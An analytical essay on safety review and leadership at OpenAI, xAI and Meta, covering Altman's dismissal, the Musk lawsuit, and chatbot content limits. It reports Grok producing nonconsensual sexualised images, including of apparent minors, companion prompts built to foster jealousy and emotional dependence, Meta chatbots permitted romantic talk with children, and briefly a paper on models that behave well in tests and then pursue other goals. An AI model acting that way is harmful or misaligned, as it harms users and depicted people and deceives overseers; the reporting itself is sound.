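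Nearly everyone who gave evidence had something to gain or lose. Musk owns a competitor, and OpenAI says he sued mainly to damage it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Amodei, Sutskever and Mira Murati all run rival companies. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former directors who testified, had lost their seats in the dispute they were describing. Altman and Greg Brockman were defendants, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI appears to be worth about $20 billion, based on a deposition. The evidence is most reliable where sworn testimony matches a message somebody wrote at the time, or where a witness admits something inconvenient.

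### GPT-4 and the December 2022 board meeting

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review models before release. At a meeting in December 2022, about three months before GPT-4 came out, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved a number of the model's features. Toner, an expert on AI policy, asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. Fine-tuning is sensitive because customers can use it to make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

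The people who ran the review knew which features they had approved, but the directors knew only what Altman told them until Toner asked for proof. Farrow and Marantz describe no other challenge. "Not approved" could mean that the panel had rejected the features or hadn't finished reviewing them.

The article includes no reply from Altman to this account. He has generally answered complaints about his honesty by saying that he was too eager to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. He may also have heard that GPT-4 had passed its review and assumed that the review covered every feature. Carelessness and deceit are both problems for a board that relies on a leader's assurances, because both raise *f*, the chance in the earlier trust calculation that a leader calls a model safe when it isn't. Toner had reason to raise her estimate of *f* after December 2022.

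### The release in India

As McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was leaving the same meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an OpenAI model there without completing the safety review the two companies required. Altman hadn't mentioned the release during many hours of briefing the directors.

Farrow and Marantz call the product an early version of ChatGPT. NeuronFeed, summarising testimony by former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell, describes it as GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine and says the DSB had not yet evaluated it. Both probably mean the same product, since Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4.

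Some OpenAI employees evidently knew about the release before the directors did. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher there, told the magazine that it "just was kind of completely ignored". There is no sign that anyone stopped the release or withdrew the product afterwards, and any review came too late.

Microsoft released the model, so this is a poor example of employees deferring to a famous chief executive. It does show that the DSB could not hold back a product if one of its two parent companies went ahead without it. Altman allegedly did not tell the directors about the release. He may have thought a limited release in one country was too minor to raise, or he may not have known the details. The directors took the incident seriously, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led them to dismiss him.

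OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handles safety better than Musk's xAI does. That weakens Musk's claim to be the defender of safety, but it doesn't answer the complaint about India. A better point in OpenAI's favour is that, as Farrow and Marantz acknowledge, neither the India lapse nor the one over GPT-4's features caused a security crisis. Carroll Wainwright, another former researcher, saw both lapses as steps in a gradual shift from safety towards products.

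Others raised similar concerns with the board. After GPT-4's release, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, emailed directors that OpenAI had gone "off the rails". He wrote that it put product and revenue first, capabilities research second, and safety third. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that she thought they had definitely reached a point where the board should increase its scrutiny. By the middle of 2023, at least two directors were willing to object and had learned to look for information that Altman had not given them.

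Sue Yoon, a former director, thought the board was too inexperienced to handle Sam Altman. She did not think he was a schemer, but she believed he talks himself into believing his own sales pitches. If she is right, he would have sounded sincere even when his assurances were false, and directors could have caught them only by checking the facts.

### GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer and managed its engineering, research, product and safety teams. In a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked his claim. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No," according to The Verge's report on her deposition (2026).

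After speaking to Altman, Murati asked Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, what he had decided about the model, which Sutskever's memos identify as GPT-4 Turbo. The memos also include Kwon's reply on Slack: "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". Murati sent the model to the Deployment Safety Board anyway.

This is the best-documented of the three disputes, because a witness described it under oath and a written message from the time supports her. The evidence establishes that Kwon did not recognise the advice Altman attributed to him, but not that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon or with someone else in the legal department. An OpenAI representative told *The New Yorker* that the matter was "not a big deal". Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead clearly and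 to stop undermining her.

Her deposition also included a question about whether he had always been candid with her, and she answered, "Not always." Financial Express' *'My concern with Sam was…'* reports her complaint that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

The review of GPT-4 Turbo went ahead because Murati doubted the claim that the model was exempt and sent a message about it. Otherwise, the DSB might never have learned of the claimed exemption, and it could not have objected to a model that nobody submitted. OpenAI could have made the outcome less dependent on Murati by requiring the legal department to send any exemption to the DSB in writing.

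Altman's standing did not shield the decision here either. Murati had worked with him for years, and she checked what he told her. In Hollander's theory of idiosyncrasy credit, people hold separate credit in each group they belong to, which suggests how this could happen despite his fame. By the autumn of 2023, Altman seems to have used up much of his credit with some of the executives and directors who saw him every week. He still had plenty with investors, and probably with many employees who knew him mainly as the man who had made OpenAI a success.

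### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI made its largest public promise on safety in 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Leike led the team, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, a share potentially worth more than $1 billion.

The promise began in late 2022, when Altman emailed a doctoral student at Berkeley who had written a paper with three others on models that might behave well in tests and then pursue other goals after release. Altman said he was thinking of committing $1 billion to the problem, perhaps through a research prize. The student had heard that Altman could be slippery, but the offer persuaded him to take leave from his degree and join OpenAI. Over several meetings in the spring, Altman dropped the idea of a prize and argued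 for a team inside the company. Leike later called the promise a "pretty effective retention tool".

Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this came from the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

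The two percentages may be shares of different totals. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured when it made the pledge, while the insiders seem to have measured the team's share of everything the company had later. OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold for the promised amount to fall to 2% of the total, and twentyfold for it to fall to 1%. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, the year after announcing it, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap. More plausibly, the company meant to deliver the computing power gradually and hadn't got far, or it never set aside that much.

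Leike took his complaint to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Murati had also insisted on a review for GPT-4 Turbo, so OpenAI's leaders can't simply be divided into those who cared about safety and those who didn't. Sutskever was a co-founder, a director and one of the most admired scientists in the field, but he could not get the team he led what the company had publicly promised it.

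Outsiders can scrutinize a leader's public promise only when they can measure what happened, such as whether a model has been released. They can't see how many chips a team is using, and the four insiders' estimate became public long after the team no longer existed.

### The dismissal

Bloomberg Government reports that Sutskever told the court he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted. In the autumn of 2023 he gathered Slack messages and personnel documents, with Murati and others supplying material. Some of the pages were photographs of a screen, apparently taken to avoid leaving a trace on company devices. He sent the memos to three other directors as disappearing messages. One recipient remembered him as "terrified". His memo on Altman opened with a list of alleged habits, the first of which was lying.

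If a co-founder with a board seat was that frightened, junior safety staff were unlikely to be very candid. He probably feared Altman's formal power as well as his standing, since a chief executive can make life difficult for a colleague who tries and fails to remove him.

OpenAI's founders had also tried a less formal check. When Altman became chief executive, he agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both judged it necessary. All three confirm the pact, though Brockman says it was informal and Altman offered it unprompted. Altman disputes that he promised this in exchange for the job. Other directors learned of the pact later and were alarmed that Altman had in effect chosen a second board to supervise him. By 2023 Sutskever could hardly use it, because it required Brockman's consent and Sutskever had written a critical memo about Brockman too.

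Four of the board's six members, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and the technology founder Adam D'Angelo, made up the majority against Altman and Brockman. Altman was at a motor race in Las Vegas when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read a short statement saying that Altman no longer worked for OpenAI. On legal advice, the board told the public only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications".

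People on a later call say that the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception and that he replied that he couldn't change his personality. One director took this to mean that he would keep lying. Altman does not remember the exchange and suggests that he may have meant that he tries to bring people together. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* that one of three witnesses at the trial on May 7 described "a toxic culture of lying" under him.

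The directors had spent weeks reviewing the evidence, but they gave everyone else only a one-sentence, vague explanation. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the plan moments before the announcement. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke to Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had also invested in OpenAI. Hoffman called around to look for signs of embezzlement or sexual harassment, the kind of misconduct that usually brings down a chief executive, and found nothing. The board's complaint was that it couldn't rely on what Altman told it, which is hard to convey without examples such as the DSB disputes.

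Altman was already well known to the public. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, the investor Ron Conway and the crisis adviser Chris Lehane joined by telephone and video, sometimes for hours a day. Lehane blamed a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can and often worries about AI. Conway told a newspaper that rogue directors had mistreated Altman. Well-connected people outside the company took sides before they could have seen the evidence, which resembles how Finkelstein's prestige power would be expected to work.

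Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange in which Altman asked Murati, by then interim chief executive, whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She answered, "Sam this is very bad." According to someone with knowledge of another conversation, he told her that his allies were searching for damaging material about her and others who had acted against him. Altman says he doesn't recall this. If the account is accurate, people who had given information to the board faced retaliation within days.

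### Why employees demanded his return

Hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and a majority of the staff ultimately threatened to leave with him. Employees could have signed because they were loyal to him, wanted to protect their shares, or thought the company would collapse, so the letter was not necessarily a measure of his popularity, although many people took it as one.

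Altman had inspired loyalty long before OpenAI. At Loopt, the start-up he founded as a student, senior employees twice asked the board to replace him, according to the biographer Keach Hagey, yet most of the staff liked him. A former employee heard that one director responded by telling staff that it was Sam's company and that they should get back to work. Another director denies that the attempts to remove Altman were serious. At OpenAI, some of his executives camped out in the hallways of his house during the crisis.

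Employees had an unusually direct financial motive to want Altman back. OpenAI was close to completing a deal that valued it at $86 billion with Thrive Capital, the investment firm of Altman's friend Josh Kushner. The deal included a tender offer, in which an investor buys shares from existing holders, and many employees stood to receive millions of dollars. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he came back.

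Murati and Sutskever provide the clearest evidence of the fear of collapse. Murati had supplied material for the memos, and Sutskever had written them and voted for the dismissal. Both still signed the letter, and neither can have done so out of simple loyalty to Altman. According to Financial Express, Murati testified that OpenAI faced a "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she feared that researchers would go to competitors such as Google DeepMind and xAI. Sutskever said in a deposition that he thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. Both also held valuable stakes in OpenAI, so money may have been part of their motive.

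Colleagues pressured some hesitant employees with pleading calls and messages. Brockman's wife, Anna, approached Sutskever at the office and begged him to reconsider.

These motives reinforced one another, because each person's best choice depended on what the others did. Such a revolt can start with few loyalists. Suppose that 20 employees in a company of 100 will leave with the chief executive whatever happens. Another 45 will leave if at least 20 others do, since their shares would then lose much of their value. Thirty more will leave once 60 have gone, because they don't want to stay in an empty office, and the last five will stay regardless. The 20 loyalists prompt the 45 to leave, and those 65 prompt the next 30, so 95 people sign the letter even though only 20 are devoted to the leader.

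Now suppose that five of the loyalists can't afford to leave without another job. Only 15 sign, nobody else reaches their threshold, and the revolt ends. Microsoft's role therefore seems important. Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reports that Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who left. Employees could then threaten to resign without risking unemployment, which made the threat more believable to everyone else.

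Researchers could partly separate the motives by comparing who signed and when. If money was the main motive, employees with many vested shares should have signed earlier than recent recruits with few. If it was loyalty, people who had worked closely with Altman should have signed first, though Murati and Sutskever would be exceptions. If it was fear of a collapse, signatures should have surged after Microsoft's offer or once many colleagues had visibly signed. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the number of signatures remains weak evidence of how many employees trusted Altman's judgement on safety.

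A future board can't easily reduce employees' affection for a founder, but it could avoid dismissing the founder just before a share sale, or line up investors who would complete the sale under a new chief executive. It could also tell a few senior people its reasons in advance. Murati said the board's handling of the dismissal had caused "complete and utter chaos", but she agreed with much of the criticism of Altman, so a better-prepared board might have kept her support.

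### The terms of his return

By the end, Toner thought the board could either reverse Altman's dismissal or watch the company fall apart. Altman demanded the resignations of the directors who had voted against him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman returned as chief executive less than five days after his dismissal, but he didn't regain his board seat at first.

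Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board after close conversations with Altman. Altman had texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor in charge of the investigation. McCauley said in a deposition that she had worried about Taylor's deference to Altman when OpenAI considered him for a seat earlier.

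The departing directors obtained one significant concession, an investigation of the allegations against Altman, which they had made a condition of leaving. The allegations included claims that he had set executives against one another and hidden some of his financial interests. The directors also wanted an independent board to oversee the inquiry. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman told two people that an investigation might make him look guilty, but he denies saying this. He accepted a "review" of "recent events". The new directors insisted on controlling it, so Altman had helped to choose the people who would supervise the investigators. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, remained on the board, which offered some protection.

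### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI hired WilmerHale, a law firm that had run internal investigations at Enron and WorldCom after their accounting scandals, to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced the result in about 800 words on its website. OpenAI said the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board and was not caused by concerns about product safety. Altman kept his job and soon regained his seat on the board.

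WilmerHale's lawyers briefed Summers and Taylor orally and wrote no report. A person close to the inquiry said the two directors' personal lawyers were among those who advised against writing one. Companies sometimes avoid written findings to limit their legal liability. After a scandal at Uber in 2017, by contrast, an outside firm published a thirteen-page summary of its investigation. Taylor says the oral briefings made a formal report unnecessary.

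Six people close to the inquiry thought OpenAI had designed it to limit transparency. Some said the investigators at first failed to contact important figures. One employee said their interview covered the few days of the crisis but not Altman's longer record. Others held back because they didn't trust the promises of anonymity. Some of the lawyers involved defend the work as independent, careful and comprehensive, and Taylor calls it "thorough and independent". People involved said the investigators spent much of their effort looking for clear crimes. Such a search could clear Altman of crimes without establishing whether a board could rely on what he told it.

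Even the other directors may not have heard the findings. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Some directors told the magazine that questions about the review could justify another investigation. A written report would have settled what WilmerHale found and who knew it.

The breakdown in trust that the review found is compatible with the DSB disputes, although people often cite the review's conclusion as proof that the crisis had nothing to do with safety. The directors could worry about the disputes without believing that GPT-4 was dangerous. They had heard that a panel had approved features when it hadn't, and they had learned in passing from an employee about a release that had skipped its review. If they couldn't trust Altman's reports about harmless models, they had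 no reason to trust his report about a dangerous one. The conclusion does count against the popular story that OpenAI's board had discovered a frightening new model and dismissed Altman to stop it.

By the end of 2024, most of the people who had raised these complaints inside OpenAI had left. Leike resigned that spring, Sutskever and Murati also left that year, and Campbell left after OpenAI disbanded her team. Several had attractive alternatives, and the departures alone don't prove that anyone forced them out. But OpenAI's later directors and committees had fewer colleagues who remembered the earlier disputes. Murati told the court that Altman continued to lead in much the same way after his return.

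### Musk v. Altman

Much of this evidence came out in a lawsuit about a different question, whether Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed OpenAI's non-profit mission. Musk, who had given about $38 million to the early non-profit, sued them in 2024 and accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman, and order a payment to charity. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) puts the payment at $150 billion.

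Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as a defender of AI safety, and that OpenAI replied he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it. Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A 2017 email from Sutskever to both men supports part of this account. Writing for himself and Brockman, Sutskever said that OpenAI should avoid an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one person's control over an AI as capable as people in every area. He told Musk not to create a structure in which he could become a dictator, and told Altman that he didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

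Sutskever and Brockman resisted Musk, who was by far the most famous founder and was paying many of OpenAI's bills. Musk left the board in early 2018. His case shows that colleagues don't always give way to a figurehead, although OpenAI was then a small research group with no product to sell or share price to protect.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, that answer ended their deliberations, so they never considered whether the defendants had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its finding and said that substantial evidence supported it.

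The court endorsed neither side's account of Altman's honesty. The time limits applied to harms before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The DSB disputes and the dismissal all came later. Even a verdict on the merits would not have required jurors to decide whether Altman misled Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, because the question before them was whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity.

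The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, said that Musk had invented his case after the fact to sabotage a competitor. Judge Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

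Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal when Mondaq's article appeared, some time after August 10. Parts of the lawsuit were still pending, and a party normally has to wait for a judgment on the whole case before appealing. On May 19, Musk had asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, under a rule that allows this if there is no good reason for delay. She had not yet granted the request. Some headlines in July reported an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) shows that this appeal was in another lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

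The remaining claims mostly concern competition. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals and restrictions on investors to shut out rivals. The judge has expressed doubts because AI companies compete so fiercely, but she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. OpenAI has brought counterclaims, which Musk and xAI deny. On July 1 the judge appointed a mediator to help settle the entire dispute, including the claims without a final judgment. If the parties settle, there will be no appeal, and no court will decide whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises to the charity they founded.

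## Product limits set by leaders at xAI, Meta, Google and OpenAI

Mira Murati could insist on a review of GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had a safety board to send it to. Companies often have no such board for limits on what a released chatbot will do for its users. Staff argue about these limits in meetings and message threads until someone senior decides. Court filings and press reports describe several cases in which the company's best-known leader made the decision, most of them about sexual content.

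A leader overrules a review by deciding against the reviewers' advice. A review is absent when the company has nobody to do it or doesn't ask the people who could. A leader pre-empts a review by announcing the decision while the reviewers are still working. They can still object, but they are then asking the company to break a public promise. Each case leaves different evidence. Overruled reviewers have usually written down their advice, and a court can obtain it. When nobody reviewed the decision, there is no written advice, so outsiders have to rely on former employees.

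Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman were all running their companies at the time, and setting product limits is part of that job. Their formal authority is therefore the simpler explanation for what they did. Personal standing helps explain a decision only if the leader achieved more than formal authority alone would have allowed.

### Grok's images and companions

The fullest account of xAI is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, the social network xAI runs, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some sources spoke anonymously because they feared retribution at work.

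After Musk left his government role in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. He repeatedly promoted a new measure of success in meetings, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. xAI had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it, but two people said this had changed by the summer. Someone who worked on the image generator often saw users ask Grok to "undress" a person in a photograph, and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time.

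Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Ani's instructions, which The Post obtained from the website's source code, directed the chatbot to demand the user's complete adoration, act extremely jealous and be ready for explicit talk. Instructions for other companions recommended emotional hooks to keep a conversation going, as one would expect if the aim was to increase user active seconds.

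Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities and that such images might be illegal. X's filters worked largely by matching uploads against a database of known abuse images, which would not include newly generated pictures. But the teams struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals, and its job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons. Other safety work fell to a few senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, three of whom announced in early December that they were leaving.

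That same month, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could use them. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Bloomberg's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that the images of minors seemed to break xAI's acceptable use policy, a written limit that its product did not keep to.

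Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if someone tricks it with a hostile prompt, the company fixes the bug at once. His denial covered only naked images, but Bloomberg had described minors in minimal clothing, and the non-profit had counted sexualised images rather than nudes.

xAI first limited image generation to paying customers. In mid-January it told users that it had blocked edits of real people into bikinis and similar clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with pictures of themselves and colleagues, and it went on producing sexualised versions even when they warned that the subject had not consented,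 as Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*, relates.

California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3, according to *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026). These steps show that officials took the images seriously, but they are not findings that the company broke the law.

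By February 11, half of xAI's founders had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba publicly thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats what two former employees told The Verge. One said that many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

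Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to make the company faster. When accused of dismantling the safety team, he replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's news page. His reply has a serious idea behind it, since engineers can send problems to a separate safety department to avoid thinking about them. But if the engineers who build a feature are also the only people checking it, the company has no internal review. xAI seems to have seen the need for specialists, since it advertised new safety jobs after the scandal.

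Most of the evidence therefore suggests that there was no review to overrule. The warnings at X are closer to a review that was overruled, but the Post reports only that they reached management, which may not mean Musk. The most direct claim that he set Grok's limits himself comes from Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with him. She told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", roughly, bolder and less politically correct. She was in a custody dispute with Musk at the time, and Grok had made degrading images of her. Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions.

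Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. If a court accepts his claim, it would mean that at least one xAI employee was trying to supply the missing review.

Musk didn't need fame to make these decisions, because a chief executive in firm control of a company can decide how many safety staff to hire and what to measure. His prominence may have mattered more outside the company. The Post describes jokes on X in which he appeared to encourage the undressing craze, and an unknown executive's jokes would have reached far fewer users. He also boasted that Grok had topped app store rankings, and average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher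 than in the same period of December. That publicity spread the misuse, but it doesn't show that anyone inside xAI challenged the decision less because Musk was famous.

### Zuckerberg and Meta's AI companions

Meta's safety reviewers put their views in writing. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in 2023 for failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 he filed internal emails and messages about the chatbots Meta had released in early 2024, some of them built for companionship. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes these emails and messages. The state argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations.

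Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors." Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran global policy at the time, thought the whole approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the product, and asked whether Meta wanted it to be known for that.

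The filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, but other people's messages describe his views, which are mixed. One employee said he thought the companions should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with characters under 18. According to a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, he asked for rules that were "less restrictive than proposed", wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations, and preferred to present the policy in terms of choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would switch the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's managers had refused, "stating Mark decision".

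| Question | Safety staff's position | Zuckerberg's position, as colleagues reported it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should adults be able to have romances with characters under 18? | No | No | In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters on Meta's platforms |
| Should the companions talk explicitly with minors? | Several objected to sexual companions in general | Not with younger teenagers, at least | The Journal found sexual roleplay open to users of all ages |
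| Should parents be able to turn the chatbots off? | Yes | No | Meta announced new controls for parents in April 2026 |

Only the last row is a clear case of a leader overruling a review. Zuckerberg apparently agreed with his safety staff that the product should not allow romances between adults and underage characters, but it allowed them anyway. Either nobody turned his instruction into working limits or someone later loosened them. His general wish for fewer restrictions may have contributed, since a team that knew about it might allow doubtful cases. But deference to him can't be the whole explanation, because he had asked for this restriction.

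His reported instruction covered explicit conversations but did not mention romantic ones. According to the March messages, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's official guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the approval was an error and that it was changing its policies.

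Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He added that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage ones for romance. He is right about what the documents show, but he doesn't address the parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also mentions a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg had wanted looser limits, which Meta had denied.

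A record like "Mark decision" could in principle reveal shielding, because someone cites the leader's wish as the reason for leaving out a safeguard. But the phrase reached the filing at third hand, after Zuckerberg spoke to the AI group's managers, they told the safety staff, and one employee told another. The managers may have accurately reported a firm ruling, or they may have turned a passing remark into one because citing him would end an argument they were losing. A reviewer could have guarded against this by asking Zuckerberg to confirm the decision in writing, much as Murati checked with OpenAI's general counsel what Altman had told her. The documents Reuters describes include no such confirmation.

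Zuckerberg's sworn deposition, which jurors watched in the same case, is better evidence of how he reasons, although it concerned Instagram's photo filters and not chatbots. He had lifted a temporary ban on filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He testified that he cares about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves", according to The Answer Detroit's *New Mexico jurors watch Zuckerberg deposition in Meta child safety bellwether trial*. He had also thought the examples people gave him were anecdotal and not clear evidence that the filters would cause harm.

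Requiring clear evidence of harm is a defensible standard for banning something people already use and enjoy, because restrictions have downsides and a handful of stories is weak evidence. But the standard works badly for a product that doesn't exist yet. Nobody could have had clear evidence in February 2024 of what Meta's AI companions would do to teenagers, because hardly any teenagers had used them. A leader who asks for proof of harm before accepting a limit will overrule nearly every safety review of a new kind of product, however carefully he reads it.

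In January 2026, shortly before the trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) reports that the company's stated reason was that it was developing a new version for them. In April, about two years after the employee's complaint, Meta introduced controls that let parents see what their children discuss with its AI.

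The trial did not decide who had been responsible for the chatbots. In March a jury found that Meta had misled young users about the safety of its platforms, and set a penalty of $375 million. After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that the platforms had created a public nuisance, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm. His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), mostly concerns features such as recommendations and notifications, and only a few paragraphs deal with chatbots.

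Those paragraphs criticise the company without naming Zuckerberg. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how cleverly teenagers evade its age checks, but Biedscheid wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that chatbot users had not followed instructions. He held that such misuse was to be expected. The order requires Meta, for five years, to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a minor. Sinha and Davis had asked for much the same restriction on adults in 2024. The restriction on teenagers is stricter than the position colleagues attributed to Zuckerberg, because it covers romantic exchanges and applies to everyone under 18. Meta said it would appeal and remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers, according to *Meta ordered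 to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026).

A leader's personal standing explains less about the decision at Meta than at the other three companies, because Zuckerberg controls the votes. Nobody in the company could have reversed him even if he had been unknown and unpopular. Several people who lacked the authority to stop the plan told their colleagues plainly that it was a mistake, which counts against the idea that his reputation had dulled their judgement.

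### Altman's announcement of adult content

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December, as reported in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. He wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. Futurism's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode* quotes him explaining the change by saying that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

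Altman's product announcement was also a claim about safety. A reviewer would have wanted evidence that the problems were under control, particularly because OpenAI was already under scrutiny for ChatGPT's effects on its users, as Nolan (2025) pointed out that week in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. Another question was whether OpenAI could reliably tell who was an adult.

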